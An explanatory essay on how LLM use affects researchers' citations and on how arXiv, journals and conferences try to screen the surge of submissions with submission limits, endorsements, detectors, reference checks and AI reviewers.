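| All three | +11.9% | −0.379 years | −2.34% |
| arXiv | +14.1% | −0.436 years | −4.29% |
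| bioRxiv | +7.81% | −0.222 years | −0.80% |
| SSRN | +2.50% (not significant) | −0.422 years | −0.92% (not significant) |

The result for books is fragile. Grouping each author's papers another way changed the increase from 11.9% to 25.6%. When the team compared flagged and unflagged papers by the same first or last author, the difference in books was small and not statistically significant on any server. Authors who cite more books may simply be more likely to use LLMs.

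The finding that flagged papers cite newer work is better supported. On arXiv, the works they cited were about half a year newer than those cited by unflagged papers with the same first author. This may also explain why the cited works had fewer citations, because newer works have had less time to collect them. The lower citation counts therefore aren't good evidence that LLM users look beyond famous papers.

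Comparing Bing's users with Google's after Bing gained its chatbot avoids the problem that researchers who choose to write with an LLM may differ from those who don't. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million visits to arXiv papers from the first half of 2023 and followed users who visited both before and after the change. Relative to Google's users, Bing's opened less-cited works, newer works and more books. Many of Bing's users must have kept using the ordinary search, so the effect on those who used the chatbot was probably larger.

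These results show that an LLM in a search engine can change what people read, and they are some evidence that LLM users don't just repeat the standard references. Feng and colleagues likewise found longer and more varied reference lists in LLM-assisted health informatics papers, but caution that some of the added references may be only loosely relevant.

It is also unclear why authors cited newer work after adopting an LLM. The free version of ChatGPT in early 2023 had little training data from after 2021, so it can't have suggested many recent papers. Search tools like Bing's could have, but authors who had moved into a fast-growing topic would cite newer work even without an LLM.

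## How servers, journals and conferences screen submissions

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions, adds that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

A quick look used to be enough for arXiv's moderators, who skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that an author didn't know the field (Singh, 2025). Fluent LLM prose hides those signs. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told Singh that the abstract of a bad paper can now look reasonable, and that the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the argument.

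If a glance takes two minutes and a careful reading takes half an hour, glancing at all of September's submissions would take about 1,300 hours, and reading them carefully would take about 20,000. Servers and journals have therefore looked for rules that keep some papers out and for signs of quality that take less time to check than the argument itself.

### Limits on types of paper and on authors

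Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced or tightened four rules:

| Start | Rule | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 2025 | Reviews and position papers need prior acceptance by a journal or conference | Computer science |
| 21 January 2026 | An established arXiv author in the field must endorse the submitter | People posting in a section for the first time |
| May 2026 | One-year suspension for clear signs of unchecked LLM output | All authors |
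| 1 October 2026 | At most two submissions a month, and three active at once | Each submitter |

*Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's notice of its October 2025 rule, covers position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) as well as review articles. The Decoder reported that arXiv made the rule because LLMs had made such papers easy to mass-produce, and many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies.

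Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak tested part of this reasoning in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* They used an LLM to sort computer science papers into reviews (including position papers) and other papers, then ran the detector Pangram on a sample. For 2025, Pangram classified 43.3% of the reviews and 23.3% of the other papers as LLM-generated. arXiv's rule therefore targets a type of paper in which LLM text is more common, but it also holds back the 57% of reviews that Pangram did not flag. Computer science has almost six times as many LLM-generated papers of other types as LLM-generated reviews, so the rule can apply to only about one in seven of the field's LLM-generated papers.

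The rule also burdens some fields more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of the Computers and Society category but only 2.4% of computer vision. A researcher who studies the social effects of computing may have to wait months for peer review before posting, while most computer vision researchers won't be affected.

Moderators can apply the rule without having to decide who wrote the text. But it sends authors to journals and conferences first, so referees now do work that moderators used to do. In their survey of the AI "arms race" in publishing, Wang and colleagues treat this as a general problem with safeguards, which often move work and errors to other people instead of removing them.

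The endorsement rule applies to newcomers, who could previously start posting with just an academic email address, Gault explains. Ginsparg considers such addresses a weak credential because alumni and hospital staff can have them. He also watched a chatbot advise his son to register with one. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the main aim is to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Endorsements take little of the moderators' time, but they also keep out people with sound work and no contacts, such as a student at a small university whose supervisor has never used arXiv.

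Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters. The *Science* study left out newcomers, so if he is right, much of the growth that arXiv is trying to contain comes from people the 36.2% figure doesn't cover.

The October 2026 limit is aimed instead at people who submit many low-quality papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that this fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Moderators could already restrict such people case by case. The new limit applies to everyone and allows 24 papers a year, about ten times what the average arXiv author in the *Science* study posted in 2022, so a researcher who posts a tenth more papers because of an LLM will almost never reach it.

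Researchers who do reach the submission limit may be able to get around it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. People who mass-produce papers could do the same, although the endorsement rule makes it harder for them to add new accounts.

Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. The limit does treat a careful researcher's third paper in a month the same as a mass producer's. But moderators' time already limited what arXiv could post, and the resulting delays affected everyone. A limit at least mainly affects the people who submit most. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

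It is too early to say whether the limit works. Submissions rose 55%, from 26,000 in September 2025 to 40,363 a year later, even though three of the four rules took effect in between. They might have risen further without those rules. Times Higher Education, in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reported 42,000 submissions in October, the first month of the limit, which is about the same daily rate as in September. That could be the start of a slowdown or ordinary monthly variation.

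### Detectors and disclosure

A journal could instead run every submission through an AI detector and reject the papers it flags. This would be a poor way to screen out weak research, even if the detector worked well.

A hypothetical journal receives 1,000 submissions, 300 of them written with an LLM. Half of those 300 are good enough to send to referees, as are 60% of the other 700. Its detector flags 90% of the LLM-assisted papers and 1% of the rest.

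| Hypothetical submissions | Sound | Weak | Sound and flagged | Weak and flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 LLM-assisted | 150 | 150 | 135 | 135 |
| 700 others | 420 | 280 | 4 | 3 |
| All 1,000 | 570 | 430 | 139 | 138 |

The detector correctly identifies LLM use in 270 of the 277 papers it flags. But half of the flagged papers are sound, and it misses 292 of the 430 weak ones. The problem is using LLM text as a sign of weak research, so a better detector would hardly help. Even a perfect one would flag 150 sound papers along with 150 weak ones.

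The sign is more informative when the LLM did most of the writing. At *Organization Science*, editors desk-rejected about 70% of the submissions in the most heavily AI-written group. They sent the other 30% to referees, so automatic rejection would have lost papers they thought worth reviewing. Organization Science AI Task Force's *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the same editors, recommends detectors only as a first step in choosing which submissions to scrutinize. This is more sensible, because an editor then examines a sound paper that was flagged more closely instead of rejecting it.

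Detectors also differ in how often they mistake human writing for LLM writing. Elazar and Antoniak tested two methods on computer science papers from 2020–2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM. Pangram flagged none of them. The word-frequency method behind the *Science* study's alpha gave an LLM share of 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, so its errors would mostly affect people who write reviews. These papers were all written before researchers had read much LLM prose, so Pangram's false alarms could be more common now if people have picked up the style.

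A screen that rejected every paper containing LLM text would most hurt authors who write in a second language, even if the detector made no mistakes. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers from China contain LLM text almost three times as often as papers from the United Kingdom, so the screen would reject a much larger share of the Chinese papers, whatever the quality of the research. Ginsparg, who is developing filters to help moderators find suspicious papers, considers it harmless for non-native speakers to clean up their prose with an LLM.

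Disclosure rules mean that screeners don't have to guess whether authors used AI. arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose it, but Liang and colleagues found that authors rarely do. If editors hold a disclosure against a paper, they penalize honest authors and teach others not to disclose. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a researcher who used an LLM to correct some grammar from one who had it write the whole paper. An anonymous reader quoted by the Organization Science AI Task Force calls generic disclosure boxes "theater" and asks authors to describe in detail what they used AI for.

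Avasthi's post about arXiv's limit shows how much more readers can learn from a detailed disclosure. It opens by explaining that Avasthi ranted to the chatbot Claude, had it organise the complaints into a draft, and revised the draft wherever the two disagreed. A detector might well flag the post, but readers can see that the opinions are Avasthi's own.

### Editors who fall back on reputation

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may turn to the author's reputation or university. LLMs help non-native English speakers write papers that editors take seriously. If editors start relying more on reputation, these researchers could lose what they gained.

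An editor could have understandable reasons for choosing papers by university. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers from well-known universities, 60 of them sound, and 100 from little-known ones, 40 of them sound, but has enough referees for only 100 papers. If the editor chose at random, about 50 of the papers sent to referees would be sound. If the editor sent only those from well-known universities, 60 would be. The editor would get more sound papers for the same amount of refereeing, but would return all 40 sound papers from the little-known universities unread.

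The effect could grow over time, because authors whose papers never reach referees can't build a reputation by publishing, however good their later work is.

Preprint servers have always relied partly on reputation. Ginsparg describes arXiv's filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review, because moderators often knew the authors and their community. The endorsement rule formalises this by requiring newcomers to find an established author who will vouch for them. The rule is milder than choosing papers by university, because an author normally needs only one endorsement, and an endorser who reads the paper can judge its content. But if endorsers vouch mainly for their own students and colleagues, the rule will favour people who are already well connected.

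The warning is a prediction that Kusumegi and colleagues did not test. A journal could test it by removing names and affiliations from a random half of its submissions before editors see them. If reputation has become more important, the gap in desk rejection rates between well-known and little-known universities should be wider in the half with names than in the half without, and wider than it was before LLMs.

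### Checking references, data and code

Some signs of carelessness are unrelated to style. In May 2026, Dietterich announced that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked an LLM's output. He wrote in posts reproduced by FlowingData (2026) that such evidence means nothing in the paper can be trusted. The Next Web noted that researchers may still use LLMs for drafting, editing and analysis.

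arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave examples to CERN Courier (2026): references to papers that don't exist, and notes that the LLM left in the text, for example telling the author to insert the actual results. arXiv looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. After the year is over, an author can ask to return, but may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restrictions end. CERN Courier describes the suspensions as stricter enforcement of existing standards, under which authors were already responsible for everything in their papers.

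An invented reference is much better evidence against a paper than the word "delve". It shows that the authors cited something they can't have read, and a careful author with imperfect English won't include one. An automatic check can still wrongly flag, for example, a real reference with a typing error or an old book missing from the databases, so a person needs to confirm each case. ChatAI, a secondary source, reports that the heads of arXiv's sections must confirm a penalty and that authors can appeal.

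Reference checks catch very few papers, which is their main weakness. ChatAI summarises a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found invented references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold but was still only 0.4%, at a time when most biomedical papers contained some LLM text. At the 2026 rate, arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September would have included about 146 papers with invented references. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the experts consulted welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Authors can also use software to check that their references exist, so invented references may become rarer without the research getting any better.

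arXiv typically holds everyone on a paper jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. A statistician who ran one analysis could therefore be barred from posting for a year because a coauthor pasted in references from ChatGPT. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv instead lets the collaboration find and discipline the person responsible.

Data and code bear more directly on whether a result is right. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI could check them. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team got a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

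Some teams worked without AI and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

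A major error is one that could affect the study's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance, and AI-assisted teams weren't significantly faster.

The AI-led teams would have been a poor screen. They reproduced 37% of the selected results, but the organisers had already reproduced all of them, so each of the 22 failures was a false alarm. A journal that rejected papers on that basis would have rejected most of the reproducible ones. A journal could still have people check only the papers that such a system fails to reproduce, which would save about a third of the human checks. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues consider 37% a lower limit on what AI can do.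 Newer models should do considerably better.

A study's results can be reproducible and still be wrong. Each event included two studies that the organisers knew contained coding errors, and their results reproduced because running the same faulty code on the same data gives the same wrong answer. Searching for errors is therefore the more valuable part of the check, and people working without AI had their clearest advantage there.

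Human checking on this scale isn't realistic for a preprint server. A team of three working for seven hours spends 21 person-hours of skilled work, so checking all of arXiv's September submissions this way would take almost 850,000 person-hours. Many papers, including most in pure mathematics, also have no data or code to check.

### AI reviewers

AI can comment on any paper within minutes, whether or not it comes with code. The AAAI-26 conference has tried this in a large pilot within its official review process, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

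The best experimental evidence concerns feedback to authors, not decisions about papers. Wang and colleagues ran a trial in which they emailed arXiv authors LLM feedback on their preprints, and found about 12.6% more revisions in the following month. The increase was about 20% for papers whose contacted authors were all in countries where English is not an official language, and close to zero for the others. Papers by less cited and less experienced authors showed similar increases. These authors may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments, so the feedback could partly make up for a disadvantage that screening by reputation would increase.

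The differences between groups are less certain than they look, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ. Even the 20% increase is only about one additional revision for every 140 papers, and a revision doesn't necessarily improve a paper. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found slightly more substantive changes among authors who got feedback, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. The control group received no email, so some authors who got feedback may have revised simply because the email reminded them of the paper.

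In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues argue that journals should run AI reviews themselves. The journal's AI would first produce a report on problems such as missing information or inconsistent numbers, without recommending acceptance or rejection. The submitting authors could write a short response but couldn't change the paper. Human referees would then read the paper, the AI report and the response, and make their own judgment.

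Part of their case is that referees already use AI in private, as the AI text in reviews at *Organization Science* suggests. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot may break confidentiality, and the editor can't tell what the chatbot contributed. The ICLR conference's programme chairs explained that its 2026 policy makes reviewers responsible for whatever their LLM writes. A journal's own system would go further by letting editors choose the model, record how referees use it and measure its effects.

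Bhargava and colleagues describe a "capacity cliff", where a small increase in submissions causes long delays. In a standard queueing model, if referees can handle 100 papers a month and 90 arrive at random times, a rise to 95 doubles the average time a paper spends in the system, and a rise to 99 multiplies it by ten. An AI that judges papers less well than a human referee could still help by taking over routine checks.

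The danger is that referees who all read the same AI report will make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ equally good referees each score a paper, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Their average score is then as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent referees. With a correlation of 0.5, three referees are worth only 1.5.

Suppose a journal has 24 hours of refereeing for each paper, enough for three independent referees who spend eight hours each. An AI report saves each of them two hours, so 24 hours now covers four referees. If their errors remain independent, the editor gains one referee. But if the report gives their errors a correlation of 0.2, the four are equivalent to 2.5 independent referees, fewer than the original three. The gain disappears at a correlation of about 0.11. So a journal could save a quarter of each referee's time and still make worse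 decisions. This example leaves out whatever the AI report contributes by itself, and the errors that human referees share even without AI.

Asking referees to write their own assessment before they see the AI report would probably reduce this problem, but the report would then save them less time. Bhargava and colleagues want journals to run pilot experiments that measure accuracy and the treatment of unusual research as well as speed. Authors can learn to game AI reviewers, and ICLR treats attempts to do this as collusion.

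### Changing what researchers gain from another paper

Better screening doesn't give researchers much reason to submit less. The Organization Science AI Task Force describes a future in which the problem corrects itself, because people who submit weak AI-written papers keep getting rejected and give up. That seems doubtful, since someone who can produce a manuscript in a few days loses little from a rejection and can send it to the next journal while starting another.

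The task force therefore suggests considering limits on submissions per year, or submission fees. Suppose a publication is worth $5,000 to its author. A strong paper with a 20% chance of acceptance is then worth $1,000 on average, and a weak one with a 2% chance is worth $100. If writing up a paper takes $500 worth of effort, only the strong one is worth submitting, but if an LLM cuts that effort to $50, both are. Adding a $300 fee would again make only the strong paper worth submitting.

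The fee still separates the two papers when an LLM does the writing, whereas polished prose does not. But $300 is a much larger sum for a researcher in a poor country than in a rich one. And if a university pays the fee for its staff, they have no reason to hold back a submission. The task force raises fees for discussion but does not recommend them.

It places more of the responsibility on universities. Promotion committees have to compare people across fields, and the provosts and presidents above them know even less about each field, so they count publications. The count used to be an acceptable measure because a paper in a leading journal took years of work. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, told WashU that universities should instead judge scholars on their best few contributions. A researcher with three excellent papers would then gain nothing from a fourth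 unless it was better than one of them. Researchers would benefit more from using the time an LLM saves to improve a paper than to write another.

Pierce also explains why universities may resist giving up paper counts. Many public universities use them because they leave little room for favouritism, whereas judging quality is subjective. A committee that stops counting could rely instead on the reputation of a candidate's university or supervisor, as an editor might. Reading a candidate's best work closely also takes far longer than counting papers, and the people qualified to do it are largely the senior researchers whom journals ask to referee.
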